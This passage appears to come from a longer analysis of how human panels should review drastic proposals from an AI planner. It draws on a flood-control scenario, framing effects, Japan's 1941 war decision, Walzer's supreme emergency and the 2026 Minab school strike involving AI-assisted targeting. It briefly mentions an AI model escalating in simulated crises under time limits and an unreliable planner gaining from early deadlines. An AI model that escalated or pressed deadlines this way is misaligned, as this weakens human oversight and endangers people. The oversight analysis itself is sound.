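| Deaths | 400 die: −439 | Two-thirds chance that 600 die: −418 |
| Lives saved | 200 saved: +106 | One-third chance that 600 are saved: +93 |

The gamble scores better than the certain option when the outcomes are described as deaths and worse when they are described as lives saved, although the expected number of deaths is always 400. The loss weight of 2.25 multiplies both scores in the first row, so it does not affect which is better. The exponent causes the reversal by making 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. This calculation leaves out probability weighting, the part of the theory that covers how people misjudge probabilities.

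On these numbers, loss framing has a modest effect. The formula favors the gamble only until its possible death toll rises from 600 to about 634, when the gamble causes 423 expected deaths against 400 for the alternative. Loss framing could therefore change a close decision, but the formula does not explain why anyone would take a far worse gamble. Fuzzy-trace theory might explain it. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this theory against prospect theory. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the options to a simple contrast, such as "some people will die" against "perhaps nobody will die". Someone who thinks in those terms may hardly notice how many deaths the gamble risks.

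Loss framing favours a drastic action when doing nothing means a certain loss and the action offers a slim chance of avoiding that loss entirely. In the flood example, however, refusing is the gamble, because it leaves a 10% chance that nobody dies, whereas flooding the district will almost certainly kill people. With the planner's other figures, the formula raises the risk at which flooding becomes the better choice from 8.3% to about 11%, so it slightly favours refusal.

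### Leaders who lose everything in any defeat

A leader can also choose a terrible gamble without misjudging anything. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses it mathematically for heads of government who know more than their citizens about a foreign intervention. Citizens who cannot tell whether a war was a good idea may judge it by the result and remove a leader who loses. That discourages reckless wars, but it also gives leaders a reason to keep fighting a war they are already losing.

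Suppose that a settlement would reduce the people's welfare by 20 units. A war would raise it by 50 with a probability of 0.1 and lower it by 100 otherwise, an average change of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −85. The people would be much better off with the settlement, but the leader will keep office only by winning a war. A leader who cares only about office therefore chooses war for its 10% chance of victory. If defeat would lower welfare by 1,000 instead of 100, the average change from war would be −895, and the leader would still choose war.

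Describing the options in terms of lives saved would not change this choice, because the leader already understands the figures, but changing what the leader stands to lose might. If citizens were more than 10% likely to keep the leader in office after a settlement, settling would be the better choice for both them and the leader. An extra penalty for defeat would also work if the leader minded it enough, but not if the leader already expected to lose everything.

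Overseers who expect to die unless a drastic action succeeds may be in a similar position. The threat of a later inquiry or prosecution means little to them. But they have a selfish reason to approve the action only if it gives them a chance to live and its extra harm falls on other people whose lives they value less than their own. Devotion may weaken this incentive, since most fused Spaniards in the trolley studies said they would sacrifice themselves before anyone else.

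Members of the flood panel have more reason to fear for their jobs than for their lives. The planner predicts that a dike failure would kill 2,000 of the city's 400,000 residents, or one in 200, and members can move their families to high ground and meet there. But suppose the city would dismiss them after any dike failure, and not for deaths in a deliberately flooded district. The planner offers a second plan, to flood three districts, which would remove 95% of the risk instead of 90% and kill 1,500 people instead of 150. If the dike has a 90% chance of failing without either plan, the second plan lowers that chance to 4.5%, compared with 9% under the first, but raises expected deaths from 330 to 1,590. Members who wanted only to keep their jobs would choose it. The city can reduce this temptation by promising in advance to judge the panel on the evidence it had, not on whether the dike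 held.

### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 tests both accounts in a real crisis with human advisers. Japan had been at war in China since 1937. After its troops entered southern French Indochina in July 1941, an American embargo cut off 80% of its oil, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The United States would not restore trade until Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China.

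Japanese officials expected their country to decline steadily. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, the president of the government's Planning Board expected the country to collapse within two years because of the blockade. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time, and advised an agreement with the United States.

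By September Nagano was preparing for the talks to fail. The memoirs of the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, which the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack published in its hearings, describe a meeting with the emperor on the 5th of that month. The army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, estimated that operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. The emperor reminded him that he had promised to settle the conflict in China in about a month, and that it had lasted four years. When Sugiyama could not answer, Nagano came to his aid by comparing Japan to a seriously ill patient. Without an operation the patient might gradually decline, while an operation would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope. Nagano supported continuing the negotiations, but thought Japan would have to operate if they failed.

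The next day, in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, he told a conference of leaders that Japan could neither conquer the enemy nor break its will to fight. The enemy would probably choose a long war, which was what Japan least wanted. But Japan's oil stocks were shrinking daily, and by the second half of 1942 American forces would be hard to oppose. He thought Japan should avoid war if possible, but strike early if war was unavoidable.

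Others were more pessimistic. In *Reflection by Prime Minister* (2025), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Shigeru Ishiba says that both the cabinet's Total War Research Institute and an army ministry research unit had predicted certain defeat. Morton describes only studies in which the Institute proposed a timetable for attacking, so the two accounts may refer to different work. The historian Eri Hotta argues that the leaders largely understood they would almost certainly lose.

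Nagano's comparison closely fits prospect theory, because it sets a steady loss against a dangerous chance of recovery. *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* (Levi and Whyte, 1997) looked for the same pattern in transcripts of the leaders' meetings. It found that the riskiness of the policies people recommended varied with their reference point, and concluded that the leaders chose war to avoid losses they considered certain. The transcripts cannot establish that this fear caused the decision, because a minister who already wanted war had good reason to describe peace as ruin.

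The comparison with surgery is also misleading. Patients usually consent to an operation and bear its risks themselves, but the war would kill people in many countries who had not been asked. The Japanese people were also not certain to die without it. Japan stood to lose an empire and its standing as a great power if it withdrew from China. If a planner compares its proposal to emergency surgery, the panel should ask who or what the proposal is meant to save and who else could die.

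The gambling-for-resurrection explanation has less support. Ishiba notes that ultranationalists and young officers had assassinated many politicians over about 15 years, including three serving prime ministers, so a leader who gave up China had reason to fear for his life. But Konoe, who wanted an agreement, resigned in October and lost only his office. Kingston, reviewing Hotta's book in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, highlights her point that the decision-making structure left nobody feeling responsible for the war. Leaders who feel no responsibility may also ignore how bad a defeat would be, but they don't do it to save themselves.

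### Other explanations for the decision

Japan's leaders may have reasoned that if war was coming, it was better to fight before they grew weaker. Record reports that Japan's navy had 70% of the United States' naval tonnage in late 1941 and expected to have 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Anyone who believed that war was inevitable could favour an early attack without any special dislike of losses. This case for attacking early depends on whether war was in fact inevitable. Record argues that Roosevelt would have struggled to get Congress to declare war if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies, which Japanese leaders seem to have overlooked.

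Record attributes the decision to national pride and the threat of economic destruction. He also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers the decision rational because the leaders debated at length between two options they hated. Mistaken beliefs also played a part. Many leaders hoped that heavy casualties would make the Americans accept a compromise, and if they thought this likely, the war seemed less desperate to them than it does to historians. However, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Konoe in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in a second or third.

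It is also possible that nobody weighed the gamble as a whole. Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, describes a cabinet that could not make a decision if one minister disagreed. To avoid dissent, the cabinet and the military agreed on policy papers that contradicted themselves and postponed the hard choices. Record gives an example of how neither service took responsibility. The army considered a war with the United States to be the navy's business and saw no reason to reconsider unless the navy said plainly that it could not win, which the navy never did.

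One case cannot show which explanation is right, and several may be true together, but they raise different questions for a panel. If the planner argues that the city must act now because its position will only get worse, the panel should ask what makes the disaster inevitable. If each expert has judged only one part of the plan, someone has to judge whether the whole plan is likely to work.

### Walzer's argument from supreme emergency

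None of this settles whether a community may kill innocent people to save itself. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that in very rare cases it may. He called such a case a supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Innocent people have a right not to be killed deliberately, and leaders may not normally violate it even to save a larger number.
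2. The massacre or enslavement of a whole political community is a far greater evil than an ordinary military defeat.
3. A community may face this evil, and the danger may be close.
4. It may have no permissible way to prevent the evil, while a forbidden act has some chance of doing so.
5. When all of this is true, the community's leaders may commit the forbidden act, and are still guilty of a wrong for having done it.

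Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thought it might have been defensible while Britain stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and had no other way to strike back. That defence no longer held once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Britain had other ways to avoid defeat, yet most of the killing came afterwards. He also recognised that the decision was a wager, because civilians were certain to die but nobody could be sure that Germany would otherwise win or that bombing would stop it.

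People who consider the right not to be killed absolute reject the fifth step. In their view, a right that gives way when the stakes are high enough fails people when they most need it. Walzer replied that leaders cannot let their whole people be destroyed to avoid doing wrong themselves. He allowed leaders to violate the right in such cases, but tried to preserve it by insisting that they are still guilty. Critics find this position unstable because it is odd to blame people for doing what they ought to do.

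The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected to the second step, which he thought favours states. If a state may kill innocent people to survive, it is hard to see why a stateless people or a smaller group may not. Walzer's answer is that a political community sustains a shared way of life across generations, so its destruction is more than the sum of individual deaths. But many groups other than states also sustain a shared way of life, and the people they would harm often belong to such a community too, as the residents of the district do.

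A more practical worry is that frightened leaders will declare supreme emergencies too readily. They may also overestimate what the forbidden act would achieve. The Butt Report, a British government review from 1941, found that of the bomber crews who claimed to have attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. A defender of Walzer can answer that leaders would probably break an absolute ban in a real emergency anyway, and that with his conditions they at least know when to stop. This answer has some force, but the same leaders would have to judge whether the conditions still hold.

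The flood example does not meet Walzer's conditions, because losing one city resident in 200 would be a disaster but not the end of the city. Anyone who writes "the city will not survive" in a prompt or proposal is therefore claiming a moral exception that the planner's own numbers do not support.

That does not make flooding wrong, because Walzer's argument concerns deliberate attacks on innocent people, and the water would relieve the dike just as well if the district were empty. Many philosophers think that harm people foresee but do not intend is easier to justify, as long as it is proportionate to the good they achieve and they do what they can to reduce it. A panel that relies on this reasoning has to get as many people as possible out of the district first, since it can hardly call deaths unavoidable if it could have moved those people and did not.

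### When caution costs more lives

An impatient member might raise the serious objection that the river is still rising while the panel discusses Japan and moral philosophy. Suppose the engineer has found danger and the risk of failure is now 71%. If the panel chooses evacuation and sandbags because flooding feels too terrible to approve, it accepts 449 expected deaths instead of 293. If it cannot choose at all, expected deaths rise to 1,429.

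Some desperate gambles are justified. In late May 1940, as France was collapsing, the British war cabinet discussed whether to explore peace terms with Germany through Italy, and decided to fight on against poor odds. Like Japan, Britain rejected a settlement and risked national ruin. But Churchill argued that any terms Hitler offered would leave Britain unable to resist his next demands. If he was right, a settlement would not have limited Britain's losses. Britain could also hope to gain strength from American help, whereas Japan was attacking the United States, the country whose industry could most easily outproduce its own.

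Neither Britain's eventual victory nor Japan's defeat settles whether the decision was right. The panel should not refuse a proposal because it sounds desperate, or approve it because the situation is desperate. Once the panel has checked the danger, the harm to the district and the alternatives, if flooding still leads to clearly fewer deaths and members accept the moral case for it, more hesitation only adds to the death toll.

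### What a written approval should state

The panel should write down its reasons before anyone opens the dike. This is how it might complete the form at a 71% risk.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | The dike has a 71% chance of failing if we do nothing, 21% if we evacuate and sandbag, and 7% if we flood the district. We based these on the planner's past warnings, today's inspection and the planner's estimate of how well each measure works. |
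| Possible results | Flooding: a 93% chance of 150 deaths and a 7% chance of 2,150. Evacuating and sandbagging: a 79% chance of 20 deaths and a 21% chance of 2,020. |
| Who bears the harm | Flooding would kill about 1 in 80 district residents. It would reduce the risk to each city resident from 1 in 280 to 1 in 2,800. |
| What we cannot undo | The deaths, and the flood itself once crews open the dike. The chair can call them back until then. |
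| What would change our decision | We would evacuate instead if the risk fell below 32.5%, or if we expected more than about 300 deaths in the district at the present risk. |

The second row gives information that the average of 293 deaths leaves out. The panel is choosing between an almost certain 150 deaths and a one-in-five chance of more than 2,000, and members may reasonably disagree about that choice even if they accept every number. The third row shows that flooding would put each district resident in greater danger than city residents face now. The district's representatives should hear this before the vote.

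The form should give survivors as well as deaths, so that the planner's wording does not determine the decision. This may not remove the effect of wording entirely, since people to whom Gaines gave both descriptions at once chose the certain option slightly more often than people who saw only one. Members should also record what they personally stand to lose, including their homes and their seats. The form should leave out deaths from earlier decisions and comparisons with surgery.

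The last row matters most if news arrives after the vote. Members who have just approved 150 deaths may find it painful to hear that those deaths are unnecessary, and the news is harder for them to dismiss if everyone signed a threshold an hour earlier. The engineer and the district's representatives need a direct line to the chair, and the crews need to know whose order can stop them.

No study mentioned here tested such a form, so the argument for it is that each entry could expose a particular mistake. Filling it in might take ten minutes if the template and calculations are ready. Exact figures can look more certain than they are, so the panel should add a plausible range to each, such as 100 to 400 deaths in the district. The top of that range is above the threshold of 300, so one more phone call to the district could change the panel's decision.

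Refusals should require signatures and reasons, just as approvals do. Otherwise, tired members may refuse because it is easier. At a 71% risk, a panel that chose to do nothing would have to sign a statement that it expected about 1,429 people to die, and explain why it considered that better than the alternatives.

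## Deciding under a deadline

The paper checks described so far take about an hour and a half, not counting the engineer's inspection. They fit into the six hours of the flood example, but the panel has to do them while the river rises and members worry about their families. Fear and time pressure both change how people look for information, but in different ways.

### What fear and haste do to a search

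In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students decision problems on a computer, with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and they looked at them less systematically. Students who searched less systematically also tended to get more answers wrong. So fear can make people cut a search short even when they have time to finish it. As a precaution, a panel could assign one member to confirm, before any vote, that it has discussed every option in its table.

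The average effect of stress on decisions seems to be small. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 sets of results from about 1,800 people and found that stress made choices slightly riskier and worse, by 0.17 standard deviations. The harm appeared mainly in tasks where taking risks was a bad idea. Laboratory stress usually involves something like giving a speech or holding a hand in ice water, so a panel that fears for its city could be affected much more.

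Peter Wright found in 1974 that students who judged cars in a hurry used fewer facts and gave more weight to unfavorable ones. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson reported in 1988 that people under time pressure first work faster, then skip information, and finally switch to a simpler method. Switching can be sensible, because in their simulations a simple rule often beat a thorough method that ran out of time. The flood panel should therefore decide in advance which facts to get first. Its calculation depends most on the risk of failure, the likely deaths in the district and the strength of the sandbag option.

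### Falling back on habit

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, the best-known account of how groups react to danger. They argued that people, groups and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on their most practised responses. This can help when the danger is familiar, but it does most harm when the situation is new. They based the thesis on earlier studies rather than an experiment of their own.

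Later tests support only part of the idea that groups under threat use less information and concentrate control. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly (1985) found that groups playing a business game used less information under threat, but control did not become more concentrated. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas (1991) found that people under stress, including those of higher rank, paid more attention to a partner's opinion. None of this work involved AI.

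The thesis does not clearly predict whether the flood panel would approve or refuse. A water board's most practised response to high water is probably to send out crews with sandbags, in which case rigidity would favour refusing to flood the district. But if the insiders have approved hundreds of small proposals from the planner, approving may be the habit. The city can weaken that habit by using a separate form and meeting for drastic proposals, so that they look different from routine ones.

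### When experts can trust their first idea

Experienced people often decide well without comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 156 decisions. In about four out of five, the commander recognised the kind of fire and knew at once what to do. The commander then imagined carrying out that action, changed it if something would go wrong, and considered another only if no change would make the first one work.

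The interviews took place after the fires, and nobody independently measured how good the decisions were. Chess allows a better test. In a 1988 study by Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall, strong players' moves lost little quality when they had only a few seconds for each, while weaker players' moves lost more. But Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that even grandmasters made more mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones.

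In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, long the more sceptical of the two about intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn them. They also warned that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that either condition holds.

An engineer who has examined hundreds of wet patches on dikes may meet both conditions when she assesses another. Nobody on the panel meets them when judging a proposal to flood 12,000 people's homes, because no member has seen many such proposals and learned which were right. The planner may also make mistakes that no human engineer would make, so members' experience of colleagues' errors only partly prepares them to spot the planner's. Members may still feel that they know the planner well because they see its forecasts every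 day.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give trained intuition a larger role. They argue that people with good judgment can use a system responsibly without understanding its inner workings, if they know enough about what it does. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard looks at the video and sees no weapon. The panel cannot check a proposal this way, because it cannot see whether a dike will fail. Wood and Rebera accept that rules may be needed when even an experienced person does not know what to do, and a panel facing its first drastic proposal is in that position.

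### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the available accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials.

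The school had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by about 2016 a fence separated it from the compound and it had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. But the analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times investigation. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

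Commanders did receive a more general warning. CNN's sources said the software for developing targets repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone used it.

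The mistake therefore predated the deadline by years, and haste seems to have removed the last chances to catch it. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that per target, since many people can work at once and some could have started weeks earlier. But Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small". The pace fell sharply after the first day but stayed high. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

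The military also had fewer people to do the checking. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff from just under 200 to about two dozen before the war. Central Command, which ran the campaign, was left with one such specialist, although it had said it needed at least nine. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had stopped funding its platform for data on civilian harm, and warned that the department might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires.

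### What AI had to do with it

Accounts of AI's role conflict. The campaign used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) says it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise blamed people rather than AI. But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting had all contributed.

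These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The military had misclassified the building long before it had Maven, so AI probably did not create the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can still amplify existing failures, and a system that finds targets faster than people can check them would do that. But errors on this scale do not require AI. Crootof (2026) notes that US strikes in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

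The people who approved the Minab strike were not fighting for their own survival. According to IBTimes UK's *Defense Officials Undercut 'Imminent Threat' Narrative*, US defence officials said that Iran had no plans to attack the United States before the war. The strike is evidence that speed, old data and too few reviewers can weaken human review of AI-assisted decisions, but it cannot show whether survival pressure would have made the review worse.

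Little is publicly known about what the military has changed since. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision. Some targeting experts hope that more automation will help, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school. But commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had, and another warning is useful only if someone has to respond to it. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

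Based on this case, the flood panel could require a named person to check any reading or map that the planner's software warns is old, and to sign the result, before the panel votes on a drastic action. If there is no time to check, the approval form should record that and give a wider range for the figures that depend on the old reading or map.

### Who set the deadline

Outside events set some deadlines, and planners set others. In *Two weeks of war*, Cancryn, Atwood and colleagues report that the United States and Israel brought their attack forward after learning that Iran's supreme leader would meet his top officials that morning. The meeting set a real deadline for striking it, but not obviously for striking a compound in Minab that had been on file for over a decade. Commanders may have had reasons to strike everything at once, such as surprise, but that was their choice, and they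 could have reconsidered it for a doubtful target.

The flood panel should ask what happens when the six hours end and who made that claim. The planner may have calculated the time from the river forecast, in which case a slipped gauge would distort the deadline as well as the 90%. The panel can call the river authority upstream to find out when the highest water should arrive. If the deadline is instead the end of a crew's shift, it is easier to move, because the city can call in another crew.

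Each measure also has its own deadline. If opening the dike takes one hour and the river needs two more to fall, the panel has to approve the flooding at least three hours before the danger peaks. Sandbagging may have to start earlier. The panel should write down the latest useful starting time for every option, because with a single deadline for "the decision" it can miss that the milder options are running out first.

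An unreliable planner could gain from an early deadline, because a hurried panel checks less. Urgent language may also have shaped the proposal itself. It may have had a similar effect in Payne's simulated crises, where one AI model escalated much further in games with a time limit. If the planner cannot explain its deadline and nobody else can confirm it, the panel should treat the deadline as an estimate and start a holding action early.

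### What an hour of waiting is worth

Suppose the deadline is real and the inspection will take one hour. At the one-in-three risk, flooding the district at once leads to 217 expected deaths. If the panel waits, there is a 38.9% chance that the engineer finds danger and the panel floods the district, with 292.9 expected deaths. Otherwise it evacuates and sandbags, with 74.5. The average is

0.389 × 292.9 + 0.611 × 74.5 ≈ 159.

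Waiting therefore saves about 57 lives, so it is worthwhile if the delay itself causes fewer deaths than that. The delay might cause no deaths if the water will not peak for many hours. But suppose one in six of the dikes that are going to fail would do so during the inspection, before the panel has acted. The city could wait passively, or it could spend the hour evacuating its lowest streets. The last row of the table assumes this evacuation causes 20 deaths but cuts deaths in an early breach from 2,000 to 1,000.

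| Choice | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Flood the district at once | 217 |
| Wait, with no risk of an early breach | 159 |
| Wait passively, with a risk of an early breach | 249 |
| Evacuate the lowest streets while waiting, with the same risk | 201 |

If an early breach is that likely, passive waiting is worse than flooding at once, because the wait would lose about 89 lives and the inspection would save only 57. Waiting becomes the better choice again if an evacuation is under way. These figures assume that flooding lowers the river immediately. If the river took more than an hour to fall, flooding at once could not prevent an early breach either, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

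An inspection is worth waiting for only if some result would change the decision. If the panel had good reason to accept the planner's 90% estimate, a finding that the dike was sound would lower the risk only to 64%, still far above the 32.5% threshold for flooding. The panel would then flood the district whatever the engineer reported, and waiting an hour for her report could only lead to more deaths. Before agreeing to any delay, members should say which finding would change their vote, because a member who cannot name one may be putting off a painful decision.

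### When time runs out

The panel may still be divided when the deadline comes, or the phones may be down. The city should choose a rule for these cases beforehand.

| Rule | Who can gain by delaying | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default | Members who oppose the flooding | The city is lost because the panel could not meet or agree |
| Approval by default | Anyone who wants the flooding and can send the proposal late | Crews flood the district although no person decided that they should |
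| Holding action by default | Opponents of the flooding, but only in part | The holding action is too weak, and the time for flooding passes |

Approval by default is common where errors are easier to correct. Under US law, for example, large companies can usually complete a merger if the authorities do not act within a waiting period. Approving a drastic action by default would remove the panel's authority to refuse when its members could not be reached. Refusal by default respects that authority, but if the city then does nothing, a one-in-three risk means 667 expected deaths.

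Evacuating and sandbagging leads to 220 deaths at the same risk, almost the same as flooding. On these figures, it is never the worst of the three choices at any level of risk, so it is a good default when nobody is sure how great the danger is. If the risk is 90%, the default leads to 230 more deaths than flooding would, so the panel should still try to decide in time. Crews should begin the evacuation at a fixed hour unless the panel tells them not to, so that the evacuation does not depend on a working phone line.

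Any deadline can also produce hasty approvals. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that the US Food and Drug Administration approved many medicines just before its legal deadlines, and that these medicines later had more safety problems than others. The agency's staff disputed the data. Those reviews lasted months and nobody's survival was at stake, but the findings suggest that the panel should be suspicious if its doubts disappear in the last ten minutes before a deadline.

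During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They kept the discovery secret for several days while they debated, then chose a naval blockade as a holding action, which left time for negotiation. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within a day. The blockade was dangerous too. American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that, unknown to them, carried a nuclear torpedo. A flood panel should likewise ask what its holding action could set off, for example whether evacuation traffic would block the road that the sandbag crews need.

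### Powers that expire

Emergencies also give officials powers that last longer than a single decision. The water board may need to close roads, enter houses and keep people out of the district for days. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to grant such powers after a terrorist attack without making them permanent. The president could act alone for a week or two. Keeping the powers for about two more months would then require a simple majority in the legislature. The first renewal after that would require 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and every later one 80%.

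Because the threshold rises, supporters have to persuade more people as the first shock fades, and a growing minority can end the emergency. Expiry alone is a weaker safeguard. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing one concerning Iran since 1979.

On the seven-seat flood panel, the chair could close roads for six hours. Keeping them closed for another day would take four votes, the next day five, and every later day six. The three board members and two engineers could reach five votes alone. Six votes would require at least one of the panel's two district residents, so the people living with the closures would gain more say as the closures continued.

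Ackerman's plan would have let the government detain people without evidence against them. The law professor David Cole argued that this would be wrong however many legislators voted for it. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to creating a separate set of constitutional rules for emergencies. In practice, a small minority could also end a power that is still needed, and officials could start the process over by declaring a new emergency. The city could address the second problem by counting every declaration within the same flood season as a renewal.

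Expiry also doesn't protect against an action that takes only an hour. Once crews have opened the dike, it doesn't help the people in the flooded district that the authority to open it lapses at midnight. But the panel can put an expiry time on an approval that the crews have not yet carried out. An approval based on the ten o'clock river reading might lapse at eleven, so that nobody floods the district in the afternoon based on a morning forecast.

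### Review after the fact

A rushed decision leaves questions that someone should answer while the evidence is fresh. After a major strike, US intelligence analysts normally review all available images and other information. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review of the Minab strike by early July, more than four months later. Central Command had also restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders who were still choosing targets might have used it to avoid a similar mistake. However, a US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

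Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In an opinion piece on the strike, Hudson proposes making that check automatic whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The AI system would be suspended from similar missions, an independent review would begin, and the government would have to explain publicly what part the system played.

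A city could adopt much of this. People from outside the board would begin the review within a week of any flooding, using the river readings, prompts and signed forms that the technician had already saved. The city should review refusals in the same way, including those after which the dike held, because a refusal, like an approval, can turn out well by luck.

Suspending the planner is harder to justify during a flood season, when the city may need forecasts from it the next day. The city could let it keep giving warnings but stop it from proposing drastic actions until the reviewers find out what went wrong. The reviewers should tell the people on duty the same day about any fault that could affect the next forecast, such as a slipped gauge, even if the full report takes months.

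## Deciding as a group

The flood panel has seven members partly because a group may catch mistakes that one person would miss. Whether it also resists survival pressure better than one person depends on how similar the members' mistakes are, because the panel can outvote a frightened member only if most members don't share the fear.

### What seven votes can correct

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is right more often than a single voter if the voters err independently and each is right more than half the time. Suppose that each panel member would wrongly approve an unjustified proposal 30% of the time. (All the error rates here are invented.) A wrong majority needs at least four such votes. There are 35 ways to choose four members out of seven, so the chance of exactly four wrong votes is

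35 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7³ ≈ 9.7%.

Adding the chances of five, six and seven wrong votes brings the total to 12.6%, less than half the 30% error rate of one member deciding alone. But if all seven rely on the same AI briefing and err together, the group's error rate is still 30%.

The table also assumes that each member would rightly approve a justified action 80% of the time.

| Decision rule | Approves an unjustified action | Approves a justified action |
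|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 30% | 80% |
| Four of seven votes, independent errors | 12.6% | 96.7% |
| Five of seven votes, independent errors | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| Four or five of seven votes, identical errors | 30% | 80% |

Requiring five votes prevents most of the remaining wrongful approvals, but it raises wrongful refusals from 3.3% to 14.8%. In the original flood example, where refusing means doing nothing, a wrongful refusal leads to 1,470 extra deaths and a wrongful approval leads to 114. On those figures, the five-vote rule saves lives only if the panel receives more than about 15 unjustified proposals for every justified one.

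The comparison changes if a failed vote leads to evacuation and sandbagging. A wrongful refusal then causes 230 extra deaths and a wrongful approval 122, so the five-vote rule is better once unjustified proposals outnumber justified ones by a little more than two to one. A city that wants a higher threshold should first decide what happens when a vote fails. The higher threshold would also let any three members block a proposal, so the two district residents would need to persuade only one other person.

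Errors on real panels are probably neither fully independent nor identical. If members' errors are identical in half of all cases and independent in the rest, a simple majority wrongly approves 21% of unjustified proposals and the five-vote rule 16%. Making the errors fully independent would reduce wrongful approvals more than raising the threshold would. A simple majority would then wrongly approve 12.6% of unjustified proposals, with no increase in wrongful refusals. The two-person check that EU law requires for some biometric matches also depends on independence.

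Survival pressure can also worsen each member's judgment. If fear raised every member's rate of wrongful approval from 30% to 60%, a majority of seven independent members would wrongly approve 71% of the time, more often than any one member deciding alone.

### Whether groups weaken hawkish biases

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct three tendencies that can push foreign policy towards force. People value an offer less when it comes from an opponent, they tend to assume that harm was deliberate, and they take more risks to avoid a loss, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

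Three large experiments compared people deciding alone with groups whose members had equal power and groups with a leader. The groups were about as biased as the individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette article *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to make hawkish decisions. Kertzer thought that group discussion would probably not have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks after early setbacks in Ukraine. Voting cancels out mistakes that point in different directions, but these biases push most people the same way.

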